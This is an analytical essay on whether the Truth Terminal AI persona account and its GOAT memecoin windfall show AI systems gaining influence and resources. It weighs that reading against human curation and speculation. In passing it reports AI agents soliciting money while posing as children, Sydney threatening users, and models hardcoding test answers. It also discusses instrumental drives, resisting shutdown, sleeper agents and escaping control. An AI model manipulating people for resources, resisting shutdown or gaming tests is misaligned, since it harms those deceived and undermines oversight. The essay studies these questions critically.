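# Are AI persona accounts early evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources?

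## What are AI persona accounts, and what is disputed about them?

An AI persona account is a social media account on which a language model writes posts in a fixed character, and which presents them as the AI's own. A human operator runs the account, holds its passwords and can approve or change what it does. Some accounts also have patrons, who give the persona money, attention or freedom of action. The best-known persona account is Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, started on X in June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. By late October strangers had given it enough of a joke cryptocurrency to bring its holdings above $1 million on paper.

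Observers disagree about how to interpret this. The precursor reading is that accounts like this one are early, weak cases of AI systems acquiring influence and resources through people. The art-and-speculation reading is that they are human performances, and that the money came from human speculators. The question remained after the craze ended. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) described AI agents that were asking people for $20 and saying they would be shut down without it. Some of the agents posed as children while asking.

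### Language models, wallets and memecoins

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to predict how a given text continues. Repeating the prediction piece by piece produces whole posts and conversations. A March 2025 Pirate Wires profile of Ayrey gives the example of a freshly trained model that, when asked for help with homework, may reply that it has to get the homework done tonight, since that is also a plausible next line. Chatbots such as ChatGPT behave differently because their makers train them further on examples of a helpful assistant.

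Fine-tuning is the general term for such further training. Someone continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and the model's output shifts towards them. The texts can come from a poet or an internet troll as well as from a helpful assistant. Ayrey could do this at home with Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. He could steer Claude, the model of the AI company Anthropic, only by what he typed into it.

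An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that turn some of its text into actions. Truth Terminal's model, for example, wrote into a mock command line, where a line beginning with "twitter post" was treated as a request to publish the rest. What an agent can do therefore depends on which tools its operator has connected and whether the operator checks each step.

A cryptocurrency records ownership on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. A crypto wallet has a public address, to which anyone can send funds without permission, and a private key, a secret number that signs outgoing payments. Anyone who knows the key can spend the money. An account can therefore publish an address and receive a large sum there even if the model that writes its posts cannot spend any of it.

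A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend, with no income or product behind it. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), a written version of a podcast by Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, contrasts memecoins, which buy no service, with Ether, the currency in which users pay to run programs on the Ethereum network. People hold memecoins because they find them funny or expect someone else to pay more for them, and websites let anyone create one in a few clicks. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, describes memecoins as a way of putting a price on attention.

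News reports usually give a memecoin's size as its market capitalisation, which is the last traded price of a token multiplied by the total number of tokens. The coin in this story has roughly a billion tokens, so a price of 85 cents gave it a market capitalisation of almost $900 million. Buyers may have spent far less than that in total, and the holders could not all have sold their tokens for that combined amount.

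An airdrop is an unsolicited gift of tokens to somebody's wallet, usually made in the sender's own interest. The commentator thezvi explains in *AI #86* that crypto traders compete constantly for attention, so a trader who holds a coin will send some of it to an account with a following, hoping the account will post about the coin and push up its price.

### Truth Terminal, March to October 2024

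On 19 March 2024 Ayrey launched an earlier project, Infinite Backrooms, a website on which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, talked to each other without a human taking part. Pirate Wires reports that the models repeatedly drifted towards mysticism across some 9,000 conversations. In one of them they made up a mock religion around "Goatse", a sexually explicit shock image from the early web. Ayrey liked the idea enough to write a parody research paper about it with Claude as co-author. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the paper to 20 April.

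He then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on his own conversations with Claude, including the paper. The training set was small, perhaps 500 megabytes by the estimate he gave Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself to keep Claude company, but that a mistake in his code filled the training data with moments when he said something Claude refused to go along with. The resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking version of him, fixated on the Goatse religion.

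Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) records the model's first post on X, on 17 June: "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." Ayrey screened its posts. The Information reports that the account had a few dozen followers before Andreessen found it, while Pirate Wires reports that it had 8,000 within a week and that Andreessen was among the first. Both can be true if much of the early audience arrived after he did.

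Andreessen suspected at first that a human comedian was writing the account's posts. According to ChainCatcher, Ayrey sent him many of the model's background logs, which convinced him that the model had written the text. On 8 July Ayrey posted the model's answer to the question of what it would do with $5 million, and Andreessen shared it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". The account soon posted that the two were discussing "buying me and releasing me". Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead.

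Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…* lists the terms in the model's reply: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator as a token of appreciation. The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, which makes the final figure look less arbitrary than it might. In another post, the account accepted the idea of making money, provided this served its "core goals" of fart jokes, poetry and the "goatse singularity".

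Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 Bitcoin, then worth a little over $50,000, without conditions. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that week that Ayrey had confirmed its arrival. On the podcast, Andreessen said he had negotiated with the bot, though in practice he was sending the money to Ayrey. He also recalled that the model's texts had mentioned a Bitcoin wallet before one existed, and that Ayrey then set one up to match. About $1,000 of the grant went to Ayrey for connecting the model to an image generator.

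Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, written the day after the grant, already noted several references to a possible memecoin, as well as posts in which the account said it had no interest in profit. According to Lazar, Ayrey signalled in August that he might launch a token of that kind. But the model had no tool for creating a coin, and for three months nothing came of the idea.

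On 10 October the account posted about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus". A little over an hour later, an X user showed it a new token with that name, GOAT for short, which somebody had made on pump.fun, a website for creating tokens in a few clicks. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit an anonymous developer, and Ayrey has denied being that person. Two hours after the account was shown the token, Ayrey publicly asked it whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later, it replied that it endorsed the coin. The Information describes the promotion as unprompted by Ayrey, which is hard to reconcile with his question.

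Another user asked for a wallet address on Solana, the blockchain that carries GOAT. The account posted one, and holders began to send it tokens. GOAT's market capitalisation was over $150 million by 14 October and passed $250 million two days later. Lazar, writing on 25 October, gives a peak of almost $900 million, and Pirate Wires reports a later high of $1.3 billion. The persona's own holding was a small fraction of the total and consisted entirely of gifts. Its value passed $1 million around 20 October.

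### Two readings

The story reached most people through AISafetyMemes, an X account that posts about the dangers of AI. In its version, as Ettinger quotes it, Andreessen paid an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and the agent then spawned a $150 million cryptocurrency. The word "millionaire" also mattered because Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, had proposed in 2023 that the real test of a machine's intelligence should be whether it could make a million dollars.

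The strongest version of the precursor reading is that a language model of middling ability produced text that led people who owed it nothing to supply money, an audience and new tools. One of them, its operator, built what was requested in its posts. The model did this without hacking anything and without much intelligence, so on this reading a more capable system could do the same on purpose and on a larger scale. Ayrey himself summed up the project in part as "misaligned language model persuades human" in an October 2024 post reproduced in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, where "misaligned" means that the model's behaviour departs from what people intended. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, by sheer humour and stickiness, to act on its behalf. The pseudonymous researcher Janus, who built software that Ayrey used, recalls in a passage quoted by thezvi that from the beginning the model's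 output included requests for more freedom to act and the idea of a memecoin.

The art-and-speculation reading explains the affair by what people did. Ayrey made the character, decided what it published and kept its money. A rich man who enjoyed the joke paid for more of it. A stranger minted a coin, traders bought it because they expected other traders to buy it, and they gave some to the account as advertising. The rest of the story could have happened the same way if a witty person who never broke character had taken the language model's place. The newsletter brainwormsusa takes this view, calling the bot an experimental art project that earned its fortune through crypto donations. A sceptic in Ettinger's report said while the story was still spreading that people were sending the bot memecoins for free, and that it had not planned anything or manipulated anyone. According to thezvi, nothing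 in the affair apart from Ayrey involved all that much intelligence.

Many people accept parts of both readings. Lazar calls the episode performance art and a "harbinger" of an economy full of AI agents. Mitew (2025), in *Eldritch Technics*, rejects the choice between a tool of human intent and a nascent autonomous agent, and treats Truth Terminal's agency as spread across a network of creator, training data, users, hardware and other models. Ayrey was similarly unsure. He told Agnew that he did not know whether the agent was in the model, in the ideas that people felt an urge to turn into coins, or in the bot, whose possible continuations he picked among. Describing the agency as distributed may well be right, but it leaves open how much each part of the network contributed, which is what the two readings disagree about.

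### Three questions in one

Part of the difficulty is that "an AI acquired resources" can mean that the AI caused the resources to arrive, that it controls them, or that it aimed to get them. For a persona account, it helps to ask about each separately, because one can be true without the others. A famous cat, for example, brings in gifts through its online following, but it controls none of the money and never set out to get any. A trading program may control millions without having persuaded anyone of anything.

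Whether the AI caused the transfers may depend on which transfer is considered. Andreessen's grant followed a request in the model's own words. Token holders who wanted a mention sent the airdrops. The largest sums, the purchases of GOAT, passed between traders and never reached the account. In each case, it is useful to ask whether the money would have moved if a person had written the posts, or if the model had written about something else.

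Whether the AI gained control of anything depends partly on who holds the wallet's private key. In October 2024, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and planned to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. But Lazar describes Ayrey as the agent's agent, a proxy who consulted the model and then acted for it. Even without the key, a model has some influence over the money if its operator reliably follows its text, but very little if he does so only when it suits him.

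One dispute is whether the AI acted towards a goal of its own. Researchers who worry about AI systems gathering resources focus on instrumental goals, such as money or continued operation, which are sought because they help with many other goals. Truth Terminal's texts are full of these. One, from soon after the grant, lists recursive self-improvement (an AI repeatedly making itself more capable), more computing power and a token launch to raise $5 million, along with weird movies, fart jokes and planting forests. But a model that had only learned to play a grasping, needy character would write the same list, whether or not anything inside it steered towards those goals. To tell the difference, an observer has to look at what the system does when nobody is selecting its outputs.

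## Why read Truth Terminal as an early case of AI acquiring resources?

The precursor reading joins a theory about goal-seeking machines, older than today's chatbots, to a claim about what one account did in 2024. Written out as steps, the argument is:

- An AI system that pursues almost any lasting goal has reason to acquire money and to stay in operation.
- It can do both through people, by persuading them, without force or hacking.
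- Truth Terminal's posts led people to supply money, an audience and new tools.
- More capable systems will therefore do the same on a larger scale and with more purpose.

### Money and survival as means to an end

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He expects the robot to resist anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, even without greed or fear of death. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and the robot cannot win games if it is unplugged.

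Suppose the chess robot expects to win N more games if it stays on, and none if its owner unplugs it. Resisting succeeds with probability q and takes effort that would otherwise have won it c games. It can then expect to win more games by resisting whenever q × N is greater than c. Likewise, if a donation would add D wins and a request for it succeeds with probability p, the robot should ask whenever p × D is greater than the number of games it gives up by asking. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to write poetry or fart jokes, which is why the theory covers so many goals.

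In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot would spend its money on books and tutors. He calls such subgoals "drives", tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that some audience members hated the idea and stood up red in the face, although his nine-year-old nephew easily explained the argument to friends.

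Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into a general thesis he calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The thesis predicts that a capable system will do what is useful, perhaps without ever mentioning it, whereas Truth Terminal often posted about wanting money and freedom but did rather little to get either.

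Bostrom also limits the thesis in ways that count against applying it to a joke account. He applies it mainly to superintelligent agents, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He adds that an agent without an easy way to gather resources may find the effort a waste. A defender of the precursor reading can answer the point about effort, because posting a request for money takes almost none and can be worth doing even if it nearly always fails. The point about intelligence is harder to answer, because the defender would have to show that the model connected money with its goals at all.

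Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds even for very intelligent agents. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards preserving the agent's current desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. But he did not find that the agent was more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources. Critics replied that his models contain no actions resembling the ones in dispute. Money is useful because it puts an agent in a better position for later decisions, and a model with a single decision cannot capture that. If the critics are right, the theory applies best to systems that plan over long periods, and nobody has shown that Truth Terminal's model did so.

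### Persuasion as a route to money

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter for a reading group, he lists six skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. They include hacking and making money, as well as social manipulation, which an AI could use to win support, steer people's behaviour and escape human control. Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

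Truth Terminal did not have overwhelming powers of persuasion. Its admirers were mostly people who already liked strange language models, crypto, or both. Reading it as a precursor requires only the much weaker premise that persuasion brings in some resources long before it becomes overwhelming. But the gap between limited and overwhelming persuasion still matters for the prediction that larger sums will follow. The reading-group summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power and suggests that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

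Omohundro lists trade and manipulation before theft and murder as ways to take resources from others. He also imagines a system that has become very poor and accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. The traders who sent Truth Terminal their coins hoped for something similar, though there is no evidence that the gifts changed the model's goals, if it had any.

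An AI can receive cryptocurrency more easily than money in a bank. Banks have to identify their customers and can freeze accounts, and a program has no identity documents. To receive cryptocurrency, it needs only a pair of cryptographic keys. For this reason, Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, expect cryptocurrency to become the focus of many instrumental goals, and they treat Truth Terminal as the most famous example of an AI agent with a wallet. They regard the ability to obtain cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources, which safety testers already count as dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checks whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet when it tests for the ability to self-replicate. Truth Terminal did not have to set up its own wallet, because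 Ayrey did it.

### From joke account to warning

AISafetyMemes wrote about Andreessen's grant on 10 July 2024, in a thread that gathered a little over 1,000 likes in three months, according to Know Your Meme. Its October thread spread much further and made the story famous. As Ettinger quotes it, AISafetyMemes wrote that two AIs created a meme, and then another AI "discovered it, got obsessed, spread it like a memetic supervirus" and was quickly getting rich. AISafetyMemes ended the thread by comparing the affair to a scenario that worries AI safety researchers, in which a goal-driven language model charms many people into acting for it and giving it resources.

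Most of the verbs in that summary overstate what the model did. Ayrey had put the Goatse religion into the model's training data, so the model did not discover it. "Obsessed" describes a pattern in its text. It is fair to say the model spread the idea, since the account posted about Goatse for months to a growing audience.

Some readers who traced the account's posts went further and called the case a warning shot, meaning a harmless failure that reveals a serious danger. They described Truth Terminal as a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a cue triggers a hidden behaviour. Researchers had deliberately trained such models earlier in 2024, using cues such as the year given in the prompt. These readers based their claim about Truth Terminal on the sequence of its posts. From 17 June to 4 July the account did not mention goats or Goatse. On the morning of 5 July it posted that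 it was switching its main source of information to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive jokes. References to goats and excrement began late that evening. Just after midnight on 8 July a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". Three hours later it mentioned Goatse for the first time, and it kept doing so.

The delay before Truth Terminal mentioned Goatse is weak evidence for a sleeper agent. Ayrey's training data is enough to explain why the model eventually mentioned it, and chance could explain the delay. If each post had a 1% chance of mentioning Goatse, the probability of 200 posts in a row without a mention would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Ayrey was also screening the output and may have held such posts back. Once the word had appeared, people replied to it, and some of their replies were added to the text the model was continuing,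 which made the word more likely to appear again. To show that a cue triggered the behaviour, someone would have to run the same model many times with and without the cue and compare the results.

The same readers first wrote that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude on material from 4chan and similar places, but later acknowledged that he had only prompted it, partly with the help of other copies of Claude. If anything, this correction makes the start of the story more interesting, because it means an unmodified commercial model came up with the Goatse religion.

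Their best evidence of influence is more modest. On 21 October the account briefly endorsed a different coin, Russell, and its price rose 30% within hours. The effect was real, though the market was tiny and volatile. A human celebrity with the same following among coin traders could probably have produced it too.

There is one sign, however, that buyers cared whether an AI was writing the posts. Lazar reports that GOAT's price plummeted when somebody took a spelling error as proof that an AI hadn't written them. The inference was mistaken, since language models also misspell words, but the fall in price suggests that people were paying partly for the idea of a machine prophet, and that a witty person could have replaced the model only by passing as a machine.

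Lazar's reading is more careful than the viral one, because he thinks GOAT's rise was partly due to the interaction between Truth Terminal, another AI account called Fi, and crypto bots. Fi had inspired a coin that did not take off, and then had an exchange with Truth Terminal. Many bots on X look for popular jokes, draw attention to them and promote new coins based on them. Lazar is concerned about the way such automated systems affect one another. Markets and laws developed around human strengths and weaknesses, and he sees no good way yet to predict what large numbers of very different agents will do within them. He expects people with worse intentions than Ayrey to release the next such agents. He thinks small upheavals like this one might even help, as a kind of inoculation.

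Calling Truth Terminal a harbinger in Lazar's sense is a much weaker claim than the one in the viral thread. The model need not have wanted anything or persuaded anyone by itself. Lazar's warning about markets full of agents could prove right even if the account was only a performance.

### Why a real warning might look silly

The episode was so ridiculous that many people could not take it seriously. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that we should expect a real warning to look ridiculous. He was writing in 2024 about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, and people set its words to music and made memes about it. On 6 August 2024, a month after "FREE @truth_terminal", Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

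Gwern thinks a warning shot will look amateurish, incompetent "and perhaps even adorable", because by definition nothing terrible happens in one. A small child who coldly threatens to kill you is funny in the same way. Adults can laugh because they know that children almost always grow into normal moral people, but nobody has that assurance about AI systems. Ayrey similarly told Agnew that Truth Terminal spoke like a teenage boy but reasoned like a toddler, and that a lot of people were making a lot of money from what was basically a baby.

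If a frightening episode and a laughable one both count as warnings, the precursor reading seems impossible to refute. But using Gwern's essay to show that Truth Terminal was a warning shot reverses his argument. He thinks there will be no warning shots, because the term stands for "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People apply it to an event that has convinced them of a risk, while others see the same event as a minor, easily patched bug. He compares this to the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, which some people cite as proof of how close disaster came and others as proof that the danger was exaggerated, since no city burned.

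An early case of AI acquiring resources would probably look silly, but so would performance art about an obscene meme. Truth Terminal's silliness is therefore not a reason to favor or dismiss either reading.

Someone who sees Truth Terminal as an early case of AI acquiring resources can still make that claim testable by saying in advance what should follow. Later accounts should bring in resources with less help from their operators, and from people outside the small circle that enjoys AI jokes and coin trading. If much better models lead only to more accounts whose operators do just as much work, the claim was wrong. It could also have failed in July 2024, if the logs that Ayrey sent Andreessen had shown that a person was writing the jokes.

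The alignment researcher Christiano (2019) suggests in *What failure looks like* that if people do well at stopping small failures early, they may see no medium-sized ones before a very large one. A few quiet years would then be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. That may be true, but anyone who defends reading Truth Terminal as an early case by using this argument to explain away disappointing results has abandoned the original prediction.

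### Can a character want money?

Another objection is that a language model only plays a character, whose wish for money is no more real than Hamlet's wish for revenge. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) sets out the general case. Models learn from text full of characters, including machines that fear being shut down. A model playing such a machine will produce pleas for survival because they suit the character.

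Ayrey told Agnew that when he first switched Truth Terminal on, it said it did not want him to delete it and felt sad that he turned it off when he had finished playing with it. This could be read as self-preservation, like that of Omohundro's chess robot, but Ayrey had trained the model on a corrupted version of his own chats. In the same interview, he described language models as good simulations of people and as "a mirror of sorts". Bostrom also warns against seeing minds in very simple programs such as ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. He adds that we may only be able to say an agent has motives if they are part of how it makes decisions.

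By that standard, most of the record looks like performance. A system with a steady goal of making money would presumably pursue it whatever people said to it, but Truth Terminal's output changed with what people were saying. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users began "farming" interactions with the account after it mentioned an official token. Ayrey later complained that "100% of all of its probability branches" had turned into coin promotion and said he would have to rethink how it handled mentions, which suggests that he blamed the messages it was receiving.

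The account's pitch to Andreessen for a future token is harder to dismiss. It proposed to sell only to people who had engaged with it enough, so that only those with a genuine interest in the project would be able to sabotage it later. This resembles planning, because it includes a threat and a measure against it. But many token pitches online have special rules about who may buy, and a model can imitate their reasoning as well as their style. The account had no tool for launching a token, so nobody found out whether it would have tried.

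The role-play objection also has limits, some of which Shanahan and his co-authors acknowledge. If a chatbot deceives someone into sending money to a real bank account, the victim is harmed even if the chatbot was only playing a character. Omohundro's argument applies to any system that chooses actions to serve a goal, whatever the system is made of. A model that played a money-seeker for months, with its own wallet and tools, might meet that condition. Truth Terminal was too erratic and too poorly equipped to meet it. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Truth Terminal pursued money, but people still gave money to the character.

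### Influence by selection

Characters can gain influence even if nothing in the machine intends it. Christiano makes a similar argument about patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns appear in a large system, they tend to dominate it unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Training could produce them in AI, because developers search through huge numbers of possible models and keep those that score well. A model that seeks influence has a reason to score well, since high-scoring models get used. Christiano expects such systems to gain influence early on mostly by being useful and looking innocuous. He adds that the details of training are not essential, and that trial and error across a whole economy could have the same effect.

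Christiano's patterns involve sophisticated reasoning about the world. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a case with less unity of purpose. It calls behaviour "fit" if it helps a model gain influence through deployment. Some models might behave this way because they want that influence or something it would bring. Others might have only a mix of unrelated motives that together produce the same behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models increasingly resemble fitness-seekers, though still somewhat incoherently. They routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing the answers to specific test cases into their code.

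People select among persona accounts when they have a variety of characters or posts to choose from and keep or copy some more than others. Ayrey favoured novelty when he picked among the model's continuations, so the public never saw the dull ones. Among accounts, Fi's coin failed and Truth Terminal's succeeded. Truth Terminal received a grant and new tools, and its operator had good reason to keep it running, while a bot without an audience depends on its operator's patience. Anyone who hopes to make money the same way will imitate the successful account. This selection can happen even if the model has no goal of attracting patrons, as long as patrons prefer some characters to others.

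Chain letters work in much the same way. A letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain may stay in circulation longer, even though the letter has no intentions. Some ideologies grow through a similar process. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that religions which emphasise locking in their beliefs and imposing them on others tend to grow, and warns that highly persuasive AI could make this selection more reliable. A language model adds speed and variety because it can produce thousands of versions of a character and answer every admirer individually.

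Ayrey seems to mean such a process when he says that "the stories themselves have agency". A body of text goes into a language model, comes to life there, as he puts it, and then spreads through people, who have to adjust. "Our memes have us," he adds later. Taken literally, the first remark credits stories with purposes, but selection can explain their spread without any. The remark is more reasonable as advice about where to look for causes. At each stage between Claude's conversations and the coin, people helped the Goatse religion along because they found it funny or saw a chance to profit.

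Truth Terminal's persona may also pass into future models. Gwern argues that Sydney became "immortal" in this way, because people wrote so much about the persona that later models learned it from the web. The most striking imitations he had seen by mid-2024 came from a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to act as an assistant. He was less sure about ChatGPT and Claude, since the growing share of AI-generated text in their training data might crowd out such material. Ayrey would like to use this process deliberately. "The memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls," he told Agnew, and proposed filling future training sets with several trillion tokens of hopeful writing (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process).

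Selection offers an answer to the role-play objection against reading Truth Terminal as a precursor, but it changes what that reading predicts. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory, a more intelligent system seeks resources more effectively because it sees more uses for them. Selection instead speeds up when operators release more personas and copying becomes cheaper, and it favours whatever patrons like, which in 2024 was obscene jokes and a rising token price. A persona that suits those tastes may make its operator rich without coming closer to escaping anyone's control. Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, from effective control over resources, which is not. Selection would produce the danger he describes only if the winning personas kept their resources even when their operators and patrons wanted them back.

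## How much of Truth Terminal's success was human work?

Nobody can divide Truth Terminal's success into a model's share and a human share, because a joke that the model writes and a man picks out depends on both. A more useful approach is to take each step that led to the success and ask whether the outcome would have been the same if a human comedian had supplied exactly the same words. If it would have been, that step is poor evidence about AI, however much of the text the model wrote. If it would have been different, something about the machine mattered, though not necessarily its skill.

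Here is the chain, with the most likely answer for each link:

| Link | What the models contributed | What people did | Same result with a comedian's script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the religion | Two copies of Claude wrote it | Ayrey set up the conversations and spotted the joke | Probably not, since part of the joke was that machines had made it up |
| Training | Llama supplied general skill with language | Ayrey chose the texts, and his coding error skewed them | Does not apply |
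| Writing posts | Truth Terminal's model wrote possible continuations | Ayrey picked among them | Yes |
| Approving posts | Nothing | Ayrey held some back and deleted two | Yes |
| Choosing whom to answer | The model wrote the replies | Ayrey chose which posts got one | Yes |
| Winning the grant | The model wrote the requests and terms | Andreessen made the offer and paid | Probably not, since he meant to fund AI research |
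| Getting new tools | The model wrote the requests | Ayrey built the tools | Probably not, since Ayrey wanted to see what a model would do |
| Creating GOAT | The model supplied the name | An anonymous person made the token | Yes |
| Endorsing GOAT | The model wrote the endorsement | A user showed it the coin, and Ayrey asked for its view | Yes |
| Promoting GOAT | The model posted about the coin | Traders, AISafetyMemes and Andreessen spread the story | Only if the comedian passed as an AI |

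### What went into the model

Two accounts of Truth Terminal's training text differ, but in both a person chose what the model would learn to imitate. According to a reconstruction of events on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, the text was about 500 of the most bizarre Infinite Backrooms conversations, plus Ayrey's parody paper. According to Pirate Wires, which interviewed Ayrey, it was Ayrey's own chats with Claude, skewed by the coding error towards requests that Claude refused. The interview is probably more reliable, since the LessWrong post also needed a correction to its account of how Ayrey had altered Claude.

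The coding error makes it harder to credit Ayrey as the character's author, because it came out cruder than he had intended. He found it funny and kept it, which was still a human decision. Someone who wanted a polite research companion would have fixed the code and started again.

Strangers also shaped the character. On the podcast that ChainCatcher wrote up, Andreessen said that Ayrey had given the model a memory and let it read replies on X, so everyone who talked to it, including Andreessen, influenced what it wrote later. Ayrey likewise wrote, in a post reproduced by IQ.wiki, that the audience put "evolutionary pressure" on the character. Because the replies became part of the text that the model was continuing, a persistent crowd could steer it more directly than it could steer a human performer.

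### Picking the best of many outputs

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same opening can lead to many different continuations. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are. At a high temperature, the model picks unlikely words more often, which produces more surprises and more nonsense. This makes it especially valuable to have someone read the results and keep the good ones.

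Ayrey did this for Truth Terminal. "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions," he told Agnew, and said he steered towards "branches of novelty". A branch is one of several ways the model might continue a text.

An operator can make a model seem much funnier by choosing which of its outputs to publish, even if he writes nothing himself. Suppose that one in ten of a model's outputs is funny. If the operator publishes outputs at random, about one post in ten will be funny. If he reads 20 candidates for each post and publishes the best, the chance that at least one of them is funny is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Followers who see only the published posts will think the model is funny almost nine times as often as it really is.

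Real success rates for machine-written jokes have been in this region. Willison quotes a 2020 passage in which the programmer Max Woolf estimated that 30–40% of the tweets he had generated with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, were usable as comedy, compared with 5–10% for the older GPT-2. Taking the middle of each range, someone who picked the best of five GPT-2 tweets would have had a usable one about 32% of the time, nearly as often as someone who took a single GPT-3 tweet without picking (35%). A little human selection could therefore make up for almost all of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

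Picking among branches is even more powerful than picking among finished posts. Suppose, again for illustration, that a joke takes five steps to build and that each continuation has a 50% chance of keeping the joke working. Without selection, about 3% of attempts succeed. An operator who reads four continuations at every step, and follows a good one whenever there is one, succeeds about 72% of the time. If he spent the same effort, 20 short passages, on reading four complete attempts, he would find a good one only 12% of the time.

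The same arithmetic applies to requests for money, which matter more to the precursor reading than jokes do. If 2% of a model's outputs mentioned money or a coin, and an operator choosing each post from 20 candidates always picked one that did when there was one, about a third of the published posts would mention them. Ayrey has not said that he favoured such posts, but a bot asking for its own money was a novelty in the summer of 2024, and choosing posts for their novelty could have had a similar effect. The account's posts are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would have asked for money without human selection.

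However, Ayrey could select only from lines that the model produced. If his description is accurate, the model wrote the jokes and the requests. An outsider can't infer from the published posts how typical they were of the model's output.

### Approving posts and choosing whom to answer

Ayrey's statements about his control over the account seem to conflict at first. In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he says that the model "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not put messages into its prompts. Blockworks reports that he approved the posts. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, he monitored the account in case it posted something racist but had deleted only two posts, both showing the original Goatse picture. He told Pirate Wires that there was "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal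 tweet".

All of this can be true, because a model can write every word while a person decides which words reach the public. The figure of two deletions covers only posts that Ayrey removed after they had appeared, so it is not a full measure of his intervention. He may also have passed over thousands of candidate posts, which would have left no public trace.

Lazar reports that Ayrey also chose which posts the account replied to. This gave him a say in who its patrons would be, because by October hundreds of people had spent months pitching their own tokens to it. The Blockworks writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the account towards Andreessen. He may have, but Andreessen had a huge following and had just shared one of the account's posts, which is enough to explain why it replied to him.

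A comedian would have been less likely to receive the $50,000. In a statement quoted by DL News, Andreessen later described the money as an unconditional research grant to the account "and its creator", meant to support independent AI research. He had at first suspected that a human comedian was writing the text, so it evidently mattered to him that a machine had written it.

The public negotiation made the grant famous, but there is no way to know whether it led to the grant. In ChainCatcher's version of the podcast, Andreessen mentions that his firm was already giving small research grants to hackers who experimented with language models in this way. Ayrey belonged to that circle. He might have received a similar sum by applying himself, with Truth Terminal as his project, even if it had never posted about wanting to be free.

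### How people made and sold GOAT

The popular version of the GOAT story gives the model the most credit for endorsing the coin. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls this an "apparently independent choice". In Ayrey's own short version, quoted by DL News, someone else made the coin and tagged the account, "which then endorsed it". This leaves out Ayrey's question, and the LessWrong reconstruction lists no endorsement in the two hours before he asked it.

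Ayrey's question invited a favourable answer. The coin was named after a species the model had just made up, and a model that continues a text in character is likely to say yes when asked whether it likes its own joke. If Ayrey also picked the reply from several candidates, only one of them had to be favourable. Nobody has shown that he picked it this way, or that he expected to profit when he asked. Even so, the endorsement can't count as something the model did on its own initiative.

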